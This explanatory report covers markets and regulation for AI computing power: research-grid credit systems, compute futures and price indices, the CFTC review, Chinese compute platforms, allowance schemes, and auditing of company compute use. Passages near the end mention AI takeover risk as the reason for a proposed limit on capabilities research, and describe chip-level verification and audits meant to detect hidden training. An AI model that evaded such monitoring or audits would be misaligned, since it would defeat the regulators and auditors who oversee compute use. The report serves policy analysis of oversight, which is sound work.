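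Extra tickets also helped when a broker failed. In another test, the researchers shut down one of the two brokers. Use of the site fell to 50% if the brokers had no extra tickets, but recovered to 75% if they had tickets for 150% of the site's capacity, and to nearly 100% if they had tickets for 200%.

Overselling makes sense for machine time because an unused hour is lost, but it makes less sense for compute allowances, which a firm may be able to carry over or sell. Overselling allowances would also be more dangerous. A SHARP user finds out that a ticket is bad before running anything, but if a broker with 100 allowances promises 150, some of its customers may not find out until the surrender deadline, after they have trained their models. A firm should therefore rely only on allowances already in its own registry account.

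SHARP had no currency. Sites swapped tickets, sometimes through several other sites, and a broker could act as a "bank" by taking a site's tickets in exchange for tickets at other sites. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that a full market would also need a way to pay.

### GridBank: paying for measured use

Barmouta and Buyya's *GridBank* describes a payment system for "grids", networks of computers that belong to different organisations. The system keeps accounts in Grid dollars (G$) and moves money between them. Unlike the banks that trade carbon allowances, it doesn't buy or sell what its customers trade.

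Imagine a laboratory that wants to run a job on a university's cluster and has a budget of G$300. The laboratory's broker agrees prices with the university. GridBank then issues a digital cheque that only the university can cash, and locks G$300 in the laboratory's account so that the money will be there when the job ends. The university's software records what the job uses, and the university calculates the bill:

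charge = sum of (price × use) over all resources

If the job uses 100 processor-hours at G$2, 200,000 megabyte-hours of memory at G$0.0001 and 5,000 megabytes of network traffic at G$0.002, the bill is 200 + 20 + 10, or G$230. The university signs the calculation and sends it to GridBank with the cheque and the usage record. GridBank pays the university G$230, and the laboratory is free to spend the other G$70. If the bill came to G$350, the locked money would cover only G$300.

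The university's signature stops it from later denying what it charged, but doesn't prove that the record is accurate. The laboratory's broker can check the bill because its software on the cluster also tracks the job.

A regulator could compare records from buyers and sellers of rented compute in the same way. The seller wants to be paid for every hour, and the buyer doesn't want to pay for hours it never used, so a record they both accept is fairly good evidence. But the largest AI companies own many of the chips they use, and nobody bills them for that use.

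GridBank also lets organisations earn Grid dollars by lending their machines and spend those dollars on using other members' machines. This works only if members earn about as much as they spend. If some mostly lend and others mostly borrow, the borrowers run out of Grid dollars and the lenders are left with dollars they don't want to spend. Barmouta and Buyya wanted a community authority to prevent this by controlling prices. They didn't report a trial with real users, and they left for later work how GridBank branches at different organisations would settle accounts.

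### ACCESS: credits that can't change hands

ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers free time on supercomputers and other research machines. Small and medium-sized projects get credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines.

ACCESS's *Use credits* lists the limit as 400,000 credits for an Explore project, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. Researchers get half at the start and can get the other half after they submit a progress report. Researchers with the largest projects, called Maximize, apply for time on specific machines instead.

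A credit is worth about one hour on one processor core or one gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. An hour on a GPU costs more. Each machine has its own exchange rate, and

units of machine time = credits / exchange rate

On Jetstream2, a cloud system for researchers, an hour on an ordinary virtual core uses one credit, and a core-hour on a GPU or large-memory machine uses two. The first 200,000 credits of an Explore project therefore cover 200,000 ordinary core-hours or 100,000 on GPU machines. A stopped machine uses credits at half the normal rate and a suspended one at three quarters, so reserving a machine and leaving it idle still uses credits.

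Since March 2025, when ACCESS introduced its *Variable Marketplace* (2025), the organisations that run the machines have been able to change their exchange rates easily. They can also offer temporary discounts. If a discount lowers the price of a GPU-hour from 50 credits to 40, 10,000 credits buy 250 hours instead of 200. According to ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation*, researchers can use those hours after the discount ends.

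Operators can also refuse an exchange if a machine is too busy or unsuitable for the work. They sometimes need to, because the rates don't automatically match supply with demand. For example, an operator might have 100,000 GPU-hours available at 50 credits each when researchers want to exchange 20 million credits for 400,000 hours. The operator then has to turn down three quarters of the demand or raise the price. Google's auction would have raised the price automatically.

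Researchers can move unused time from one machine to another at the official exchange rates, if the operator agrees. But they can't transfer credits or machine time between projects, even if both projects are their own. The leader of a project with 50,000 spare hours can't sell them to a project that has run out, but can add eligible collaborators who need the time for the same project. Researchers lose any unused machine time when the allocation period ends.

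The ban on transfers fits how ACCESS allocates time. Reviewers assess each project's plans and examine large requests more closely, and a project that could buy credits would avoid some of that scrutiny. When reviewers recommend much more time for Maximize projects than the machines can provide, a formula cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with National Science Foundation grants.

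A compute regulator couldn't base its chip weights on ACCESS's exchange rates. Operators adjust the rates to attract or discourage users, so a low rate may mean only that a machine is unpopular. If a regulator gave a similar discount on an unpopular chip, firms could do more computing with the same allowances.

### Why many of these markets disappeared

By 2005, researchers had been proposing markets for computer time for decades, but few organisations used them. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues tried to explain why in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*. In the 1960s, most shared computers had a single owner and cooperative users, so pricing seemed more trouble than it was worth, and researchers worked on keeping machines busy instead. Later markets never got a proper field test, and researchers often had to create artificial shortages to test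 them at all.

Shneidman and colleagues also thought that users would have to agree on what the market was for. An auction gives machines to whoever values them most if budgets are fair, but some people would rather favor small experiments or underrepresented groups. Users would have to predict what they needed, often minutes or days ahead, which is hard when a program's needs change a lot with its inputs. They would also have to decide what a few hours of processor time were worth in a currency that couldn't buy anything else.

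That currency could cause problems too. Heavy users may run out of tokens, and prices can shift as users join or hoard. If ten users each spend 100 tokens on a total of 100 hours of machine time, an hour costs 10 tokens. If five more users join with 100 tokens each, the price rises to 15 and everyone's savings buy a third less. If two of the original ten hoard their tokens instead, the price falls to 8, but it could jump when they start spending.

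Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money but knew researchers would hate losing machine time to richer peers. They pointed out that research grants may already have much the same effect.

Many people didn't want to bid. Most people would rather start a program and forget about it until it finishes. The paper on *Tycoon*, another market system from the same period, criticizes earlier designs for making users either bid constantly or wait a long time for machines.

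*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two auctions that ran on real systems, one on PlanetLab and one on a sensor network. Some users wouldn't or couldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers added a "buy-it-now" option at a higher price. They also taxed savings to discourage hoarding. With a tax of 10% a week, for example, a user who saved 100 tokens would have about 66 left after four weeks.

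Several of these problems would matter less for compute allowances, because AI firms already pay for compute with real money and can hire people to trade for them. But predicting demand would still be difficult, because a firm might have to plan for a whole year. A regulator would also still have to decide whether allowances should go to whoever pays the most.

Shortages of computing power for AI have brought the idea back. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a market for machine-learning training, with prices that change over time. Users tell the market how many credits each job is worth to them. The paper argues that such a currency also needs controls on inflation and sudden price changes.

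## Commercial compute exchanges and futures

Companies have also tried to build commercial markets in computing power. In 2014 a group of German technologists and financial-platform operators launched the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, where firms could buy and sell spare cloud capacity. It closed two years later. According to Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset*, the exchange's chief executive, Randolf Roth, found general-purpose processors too hard to standardise and different providers' systems too expensive to connect. The founders had hoped to add futures later but never did.

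AI chips are somewhat easier to standardise because Nvidia makes most of them, so an order for H100 hours at least specifies a product. But the memory, network and cooling around the chip differ between data centres. Silicon Data, a startup that publishes rental prices for AI chips, found that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38%, according to the newsletter Transformer. If one H100 runs 38% slower than another, a job that takes 100 hours on the faster chip takes about 161 on the slower one.

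### How companies buy and resell compute

The world spent about $360 billion on AI compute in 2025. The largest cloud companies and AI developers negotiate huge contracts with one another. Smaller firms often rent from "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that own AI chips and rent them out. According to *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025), an AI company typically phones a provider to ask for a price, which makes it hard to shop around.

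Many of these contracts run for years. They give the customer capacity and the operator an income, provided that both companies survive. Suppose a startup reserves 1,000 chips for three years at $3 an hour each, or about $79 million in total. If it later needs only 600, it still pays $10.5 million a year for the 400 idle chips. A broker might find another company to take them at $2.40 an hour and charge a 5% fee. The startup would then recover about $8 million a year, cutting its annual loss to about $2.5 million.

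Many of the brokers are informal, and buyers may struggle to check whether a price is fair or whether the broker controls the chips. Online marketplaces try to fix this. Compute Exchange lists chips by location, rental period, price and availability, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil*. SF Compute, in San Francisco, has sold short blocks of time on large clusters and let customers resell time they didn't need. Architect Financial Technologies, which also runs a futures exchange in Bermuda, has opened a platform where companies bid to supply inference instead of chips. Its founder, Brett Harrison, thinks inference may be easier to standardise.

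Auctions could also take account of buyers who would accept more than one kind of chip. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 B200-hours and 2,000 H100-hours to sell. Firm A would pay $5,000 for the B200 time or $4,500 for the H100 time, while Firm B can use only the B200s and would pay $4,800. If the data centre sells the B200 time to the highest bidder, A gets it and the H100 time goes unsold. If a program considers all the bids together, it gives the H100 time to A and the B200 time to B, and the total value to the buyers is $9,300 instead of $5,000. OneChronos, an exchange company, and Auctionomics, the auction theorist Paul Milgrom's firm, announced plans for a market like this in 2025. It would resemble Google's internal auction, but with real money and many sellers.

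### How a price index works

A futures contract needs a price that both sides accept, but the prices in most compute deals are private. Index companies collect as many prices as they can, adjust them to a standard product and average them. Suppose an index company learns of three H100 deals in one day:

| Deal | Hours | Price | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cluster | 10,000 | $2.60 | none | $2.60 |
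| Cluster with a faster network | 20,000 | $2.90 | −$0.20 | $2.70 |
| Cluster in a cheap region | 10,000 | $2.30 | +$0.30 | $2.60 |

The index, weighted by hours, is $2.65. The adjustments depend partly on judgement. If the faster network is really worth $0.40, the index should be $2.55.

The main index companies also collect different prices. Silicon Data uses both completed deals and quoted prices, which makes its index smoother. Ornn, the startup that matches spare capacity with short-term customers, uses only completed deals, so its index is harder to manipulate but more volatile. Compute Desk combines private deals with published neocloud prices to estimate what one-year reservations cost in the US, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026).

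Silicon Data's H100 price was 40% above Ornn's in April 2026 and about 10% above it in June. Semafor notes that neither firm can see the contracts between the biggest companies, so both rely on prices from smaller neoclouds, which tend to be more volatile.

### Hedging 100,000 GPU-hours

CME's proposed futures are based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, and traders could buy contracts for any of the next 36 months, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). A buyer would receive the difference in cash if the index ends above the purchase price, and pay the difference if it ends below.

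Suppose a firm plans a job that will use 100,000 H100-hours in six months' time. The futures price for that month is $3 an hour, so the firm expects to spend $300,000. It buys 137 contracts, which cover 100,010 hours. When the month comes, it rents chips at the going rate and settles the futures:

| | Index ends at $4 | Index ends at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of renting chips | $400,000 | $200,000 |
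| Result on futures | gains $100,010 | loses $100,010 |
| Total cost | $299,990 | $300,010 |

Fees for trading and settling the contracts would total about $940 at CME's planned rates for non-members. The firm's broker would also charge a fee. The firm would need spare cash to cover daily losses, as in the carbon market.

A neocloud faces the opposite risk, so it would sell futures. Some already hedge with private contracts. Luxor, which used to serve mainly bitcoin miners, offers data-centre operators a fixed income per server per hour. If the agreed price is $2.50 and the market price falls to $1.90, the operator receives $0.60, and if the market price rises to $3.20, the operator pays $0.70. Luxor's contracts so far total tens of millions of dollars, a tiny amount compared with the rental market.

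Banks can't buy machine time now and hold it for later delivery the way they do with carbon allowances. The price of a compute future therefore depends mainly on the rents traders expect and could be far above or below today's rent.

### What the hedge doesn't cover

In the example, the firm paid exactly the index price for its chips. In practice it might need another kind of chip, or chips in a region where prices move differently. Let F be the futures price when the firm buys, S the final index price and P the price the firm actually pays to rent. Its total cost per hour is

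P − (S − F) = F + (P − S)

The futures fix F, but P − S can still change. Traders call that difference the basis, and the risk that it changes unfavorably is basis risk.

Suppose the firm needs chips in Frankfurt, where they normally cost $0.20 an hour more than the index. It expects to pay $3.20 an hour, or $320,000 in total. The index rises to $4, but a local shortage pushes the Frankfurt price to $4.50. The firm pays $450,000 in rent and gains $100,010 on its futures, so the job costs about $350,000. That is about $30,000 more than it planned to spend. Without the hedge, it would have spent $130,000 more than planned.

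The gap between Silicon Data's and Ornn's indices suggests how large basis risk can be. Suppose a firm rents 100,000 hours of compute at Ornn's price, which rises from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour. If Silicon Data's price starts 40% higher than Ornn's and ends 10% higher, it falls from $2.80 to $2.75. If the firm had bought futures on Silicon Data's index for the same number of hours at $2.80, it would lose $5,000 on them while its rent rose by $50,000.

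A firm can reduce basis risk by choosing the number of contracts carefully. The best number of index hours to buy for each hour it needs is

h = ρ × σ_P / σ_S

σ_P and σ_S are the typical sizes of changes in the firm's own price and in the index, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always move together in proportion. If the firm's price typically moves by $0.60, the index by $0.50 and the correlation is 0.8, then h is 0.96 and the firm should buy about 132 contracts.

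That hedge still leaves √(1 − ρ²), or 60%, of the original swing, so the firm's typical surprise falls from $60,000 to $36,000. This is useful but far from the near-perfect result in the first example. Nobody has a long enough record of compute prices to estimate the correlation well, especially for chips released this year.

CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that its indices will follow on-demand prices, which customers pay when they rent by the hour without a commitment. A firm about to sign a one-year contract would therefore be better off with futures on Compute Desk's index. In a severe shortage, a firm might collect money on its futures and still be unable to find any chips.

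### The American contracts are on hold

CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026. Its rival ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is preparing futures with Ornn. Both need to satisfy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which doesn't allow exchanges to list futures that are easy to manipulate. The price used for cash settlement has to be reliable, public and timely, and come from a market with plenty of trading.

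In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published in August, the CFTC doubted that compute prices were reliable enough to base derivatives on. It described a fragmented market where most deals are private and a few dominant companies may have a lot of pricing power. It asked whether it should permit a contract based on prices that it may be unable to observe or verify, and how an exchange could stop a cloud company from moving an index by changing its advertised prices or holding back capacity. It also asked about limits on the size of traders' positions, protection for small investors and futures with no end date.

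According to Reuters, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said that America "cannot win the AI race" without a robust derivatives market for compute. The document also cites electricity, which traders can't easily store either, as a market that faced similar problems.

More than 100 people and organisations responded (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Ornn argued that the CFTC could apply existing law, which already has protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that trading might otherwise move offshore.

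In September the CFTC extended its review of CME's contracts by 45 days, to 9 November, because they raised "novel or complex" issues (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). It then asked CME to accept a further delay. CME agreed to another 60 days, provided that no other regulated exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime (金融界, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫*, 2026). This condition would stop a rival from winning over traders while CME waited. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

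The review now runs until 8 January 2027. Meanwhile, on 3 December, a trading venue in Cyprus listed four cash-settled contracts under EU rules, based on Compute Desk's indices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Only professional traders who become members can use the venue. *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), a press release from the company that supplies the venue's technology, calls it the first market of its kind under those rules. The contracts won't be much use for hedging unless enough firms trade them.

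### Why companies want compute futures

The strongest argument for compute futures is that they could make data centres cheaper to finance. A neocloud borrows money to buy chips and repays it from rent, so its lenders must guess what the chips will earn several years ahead. Those guesses can be badly wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once the next generation of chips shipped in volume. But the rental price of the H100, a Hopper chip, rose 63% in one month in spring 2026, according to Ornn.

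Lenders sometimes accept chips as security for a loan. In 2024, the Australian bank Macquarie helped arrange a $500 million loan to the neocloud Lambda, backed by Lambda's Nvidia chips. But loans that rely on chips alone are rare. CoreWeave's lenders also rely on its customers' long contracts, so they can worry less about how quickly the chips will lose value.

A neocloud without such customers could sell futures instead. Suppose it needs to earn $2 an hour from each chip to repay its loan and can sell futures at $2.60. If the market rent falls to $1.50, the neocloud gains $1.10 an hour on the futures and can still repay. A bank should then accept a lower interest rate, because a fall in prices is less likely to bankrupt the borrower. Smaller neoclouds would gain the most, since many now pay interest of more than 10%.

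Futures can't protect the neocloud if its chips go unrented while the index stays high. Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, acknowledges that futures don't fix weak demand or bad investments, but says they let companies separate market prices from the risks of their own business.

### Thin trading and manipulation

Futures markets work best when the largest buyers and sellers use them, but in compute those companies may not want to. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, said in 2025 that companies like Google and Meta benefit from opaque and bundled prices. They can also supply much of their own compute. CoreWeave, whose founders used to run energy hedge funds, doesn't have a busy compute-trading desk, which Semafor takes as a sign that large companies may be slow to join.

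An index may be cheap to move if few companies trade at the prices it uses. Suppose an index averages the prices of on-demand deals covering 50,000 GPU-hours a day, and a trader rents 5,000 of those hours from a friendly company at $1 above the market price. The index rises by $0.10 per GPU-hour. Doing this every day for a month costs at most $150,000. If the trader holds 10,000 futures, which cover 7.3 million hours, the increase adds $730,000 to their value. With a limit of 1,000 futures per trader, the gain would be only $73,000 and the scheme would lose money. But if the friendly company returns the extra dollar, the scheme costs almost nothing and a position limit only reduces the profit.

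Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, has raised the problem of trades between related companies. David Wender, a former trader who now works on measuring compute, describes a subtler way to inflate the index. A cloud company could report a high price for its chips while secretly giving the customer a discount on storage. The customer would pay no more overall, but the index would rise and the company's chips would look more valuable to its lenders.

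Compute Desk's chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, warned the CFTC that someone would probably manipulate indices that use on-demand prices, because those markets are small and cheap to influence. He has an obvious commercial interest, since CME chose a competitor's on-demand index. But his argument is sound, although an index that used only long reservations would also have a drawback, because there are fewer of them and they are private.

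DRW and Jump Trading also have conflicts of interest, because both plan to trade CME's contracts and have invested in Silicon Data, whose index would determine the payouts. CME would have to make sure that neither firm could influence the index or see it early.

### Leverage

A futures trader deposits only part of a position's value. Suppose a neocloud sells 1,000 contracts at $2.50, covering $1.8 million of computing, and deposits 20%, or $365,000. If the price then rises 63%, as the H100's did in a month, the neocloud owes about $1.15 million, more than three times its deposit.

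If compute prices rise, a neocloud that has sold futures has to pay its losses right away, though it will eventually earn the money back if it rents out its chips at market prices. If it can't pay, its broker will close the position by buying futures, which pushes the price up further and may force other sellers to do the same. Economists call this a margin spiral. A neocloud that has already rented out its chips at a fixed price is in more trouble, because it had no price risk to hedge before it sold futures, and its income doesn't rise to cover the losses.

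If compute prices crashed, traders who had bet on them rising would have to find cash quickly, perhaps by selling shares in technology companies. Data centres would also be earning less, so some of their loans would go bad. Futures could spread those losses faster, though they wouldn't cause them. Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, thinks the main danger comes from the debt companies have taken on to build data centres for demand that may not arrive.

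Transformer compares compute with the markets the energy company Enron tried to build around 2000. Enron failed to turn internet bandwidth into a commodity, and its traders helped cause a power crisis in California by creating artificial electricity shortages. Neither product was easy to store. Regulated exchanges would make a repeat less likely, because they collect deposits and watch for unusual trading. But Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, points out that the CFTC has no authority over the technology companies that supply the compute and the prices.

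### China's public compute platforms

China's government wants to connect the country's data centres so that customers can find and use spare capacity anywhere. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published an action plan for compute interconnection. The ministry aims to have common standards and rules by the end of 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms that connect public computing resources from leading providers. By 2028 it wants standardised connections to cover most public compute.

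The plan gives each pool of computing resources a code that describes its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. Platforms are to use the same codes when they register, measure and trade compute. The ministry also wants rules for pricing, independent checks on quality, and services that sell computing by the "card-hour" (GPU-hour). These are some of the things the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange lacked, and a government can require or pay for them where a small company could not.

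*算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, describes local platforms such as the one in Longyou, a county in Zhejiang province. Longyou didn't want to risk building a large data centre, so since 2024 a county-owned company has been building a platform that sells capacity from data centres in Zhejiang, Guangdong, Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. The platform handles more than ten types of chip and bills by the second. Where possible, it sends training to the west of the country and inference to the east, nearer to users.

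CAICT reports that companies on the platform pay 25% less for compute on average, but doesn't give the underlying prices. The platform is also small, with a total capacity of just over 100 petaFLOP per second, roughly that of 100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations.

Some local governments subsidise compute directly. Chengdu uses "compute vouchers" (算力券) to support research institutions, large AI models and highly skilled specialists. In Pinghu, Zhejiang, the government pays part of the bill while the data centre and the service company each lower their prices. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced a national programme to make compute cheaper and easier to get for small and medium-sized firms. Its goal is a "universal computing service system" by the end of 2028, according to Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing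 power to SMEs* (2026).

A voucher makes compute cheaper for the firm that holds it, so it differs from an allowance even though both might appear as a balance in an online account. If a voucher covers 30% of a ¥100,000 bill, the firm pays ¥70,000 and will probably use more compute than it otherwise would. An allowance scheme with a tight cap makes compute more expensive. If a government did both, the vouchers would mostly raise the price of allowances, because the subsidised firms would compete for the same fixed supply.

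The interconnection plan doesn't include a "compute bank" (算力银行). Because computing can't be stored, such a bank could only record who had lent machine time and was owed some in return, much like GridBank. If a company lent 1,000 idle GPU-hours in January and asked for 1,000 back in June, the bank would need to find chips that were free in June. If all the lenders wanted their hours back in the same busy month, the bank would have to rent chips at high prices or make them wait. A bank for compute allowances would be much safer, as long as the allowances didn't expire, because it could hold the allowances until their owners wanted them.

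### What an allowance market could reuse

Exchanges and brokers that trade compute could use much of the same staff and software to trade allowances. They already know many of the buyers and sellers. China's codes would also help a regulator, because they identify the type and location of the machine a customer is renting.

Allowance futures should be easier to run than compute futures. Every allowance in a scheme is identical, so no one has to adjust its price for network speed or location. Sellers could settle by transferring allowances through the registry, which removes the need for an index. A large holder could still try to corner the supply.

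An allowance doesn't come with chips, so the firm with the 100,000-hour job would have to get both and might end up with only one. The auctions that OneChronos and Auctionomics propose could solve this by letting the firm bid for both as a bundle and get either all of it or nothing.

If each allowance covers a million H100-hours, as in the example at the start, this firm needs only a tenth of one. The regulator could issue smaller allowances. Alternatively, cloud companies could hold the allowances and include their cost in the hourly price, so that small customers would never have to trade them.

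The two prices would also affect each other. Suppose there are chips for 100 million hours of use next month, and firms would use all of them at a total price of $3 an hour. If the cap allows 120 million hours, there are more allowances than firms can use, so allowances are worth nothing and the $3 is all rent. If the cap allows only 80 million hours, firms compete for allowances, and the total price might rise to $4. But a fifth of the chips stand idle, so their owners cut rents to attract customers. Rent might fall to $2, leaving $2 for the allowance.

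A firm that had bought compute futures at $3 would have hedged its rent but not the price of allowances. It would save $1 an hour on rent, lose $1 on the futures and pay $2 for allowances, so its 100,000 hours would cost $500,000 instead of the $300,000 it planned. To fix its costs, it would have needed allowance futures as well. The rents that neoclouds charge would fall because of the regulator's decision, and banks that had lent against the chips would want to know about the cap years in advance.

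## Measuring compute use: verified company disclosures

An allowance scheme needs a reliable record of how much compute each company has used. In November 2026, Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures that could provide one, and a week later Dean and Larsen set out the steps. They want to slow down AI research and don't propose a market, but a market would need most of the same records.

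### From the log to the public report

Each company would first build a database of everything its chips do. The entry for a research job would list the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, the GPU-hours, and the code and data used, with links to any AI agents the job started. The entry for customer use would list the customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the conversation is later used in training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless it had promised the customer not to store one.

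The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. The most important category is "capabilities R&D", which covers any research that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes training runs, experiments with algorithms, work on training data and the AI agents that help with any of these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare chips or new racks not yet switched on.

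Finally, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an example of a disclosure before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
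| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If we include the customer conversations that feed into training, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%.

The report would also explain the method, give the weight for each chip, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other R&D" category, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they used 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

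Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They want companies to move it as soon as possible to a document that carries real liability, such as a financial report. Chief executives and boards would then probably check the numbers carefully themselves, because they wouldn't want to sign a false statement.

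### A 15% limit that companies can't trade

The second half of the proposal would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to agree on something more lasting. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

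Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would move compute away from the riskiest research only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. But they want the government to speed up work on verification now, because it couldn't carry out their plan without preparation.

A percentage limit lets the amount of research grow with a company's total compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and cuts capabilities research from 66 units to 15 to meet a 15% limit. If its compute then grows 2.6-fold a year, the limit rises to 39 units after one year and 101 after two, passing the original 66 after about a year and a half. The company can also raise its limit by buying more chips to serve customers, much as a company under benchmarking can earn more free allowances by producing more.

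The proposal doesn't let companies trade unused room under the limit. A company that uses only 10% of its compute for capabilities research can't sell the 5% it has left. As with MIRI's fixed ceilings, trade could let the leading company do far more research than the limit was meant to allow.

### Weighting the chips

The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, and acknowledges that this ignores memory and software. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) presents an alternative, an Epoch AI index that rates one GB300 as highly as eight H200s. The index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A company with much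 shorter requests might need different ratings.

The choice of weights can decide whether a company is within the limit. Suppose capabilities research is limited to 15% of a company's compute use, and a company uses 10 million H200-hours for that research and 10 million GB300-hours to serve customers. If the regulator counts a GB300 as 2.5 H200s because of its peak speed, research makes up 10 million out of 35 million weighted hours, or 29%, which is well over the limit. If the regulator counts it as 8 H200s, research makes up 10 million out of 90 million, or 11%, which is under the limit.

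Publishing the weights, as Dean and Larsen recommend, would let outsiders redo the calculation. In an allowance scheme the regulator should also set the weights, because a company would choose the ones that required the fewest allowances. The regulator would have to update them as new chips came out. On Epoch AI's index, Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300. If the regulator counted each VR200 as a GB300 for the chip's first year, it would miss more than half of the VR200's capacity.

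Giving each type of chip a single weight is safer than using separate weights for training and inference, though it's less accurate. With separate weights, the number of allowances a company owed for a GB300-hour would depend on what it said the chip was doing, so a mistake about the chip's purpose would make the total wrong.

### What an auditor would have to check

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see goes to the uses the company reports and that the company has no other compute. The second task is harder to finish, because an auditor can read every entry in a log without learning about a data centre that isn't in it.

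Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for ways around it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This estimate depends on auditors doing both of Lifland's tasks well. Auditors haven't yet tried the method on real companies, and until they do, a regulator should treat the estimate as a target.

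A company's report can be wrong because executives lie or because employees hide compute from them. It can also be wrong when nobody means to deceive. If a limit makes capabilities research scarce, staff will tend to put unclear projects in another category or rely more on other companies' work. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing either.

An earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project gives some idea of the access auditors would need. It describes auditors working inside AI companies with the access of privileged employees, and suggests interviewing and protecting whistleblowers. This is far more intrusive than a carbon audit, where an inspector can learn most of what matters from fuel invoices.

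### Company logs

A regulator could measure compute in a company's own logs, in a cloud provider's billing records or on the chips.

Company logs contain the most detail and are probably the only source that records why someone ran a job. But the company that has to pay for allowances also controls the logs. In late 2026, the standard log that Dean and Larsen describe was still a proposal.

The privacy and security risks are high. The log would contain customers' conversations, and its research entries could help a rival or a foreign spy work out how the company was building its next model. An auditor with a copy would need to protect it as carefully as the company does. Leaving out some customers' transcripts protects their privacy, but the auditor then has to judge what those customers were doing from token counts and the other records.

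### Cloud providers' billing records

Cloud providers already record how much compute each customer uses so they can bill for it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could use billing and basic technical data to measure a customer's compute and tell large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code. Providers would need access to the code and data to check anything more detailed, such as what data a model learned from or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

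Like GridBank's bills, these records are much less useful when the provider and the AI company are the same firm or close partners, as they often are at the frontier. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover a company's internal compute use too.

In 2024 the US was starting to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The requirement came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026 ChinaTalk still had to estimate China's total compute. Two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on the needs of Chinese AI models, both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk considers that figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude, partly because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. The US export rule from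 November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, but it doesn't give the government a running total of anyone's compute use.

### Metering on the chip

A chip could also report on its own use. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two startups working on verification. Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected part of an AI chip and can confirm whether the chip is running a certain model or doing training. Outsiders see only a yes or no answer. Amodo Design's method reruns parts of a workload and compares the results, so an auditor can check that a data centre is running an approved model and not training a new one.

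Both methods need the inspected company or country to cooperate, and neither can find training in a hidden data centre. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, think a full picture would take at least six layers of checks, including network monitoring and staff interviews.

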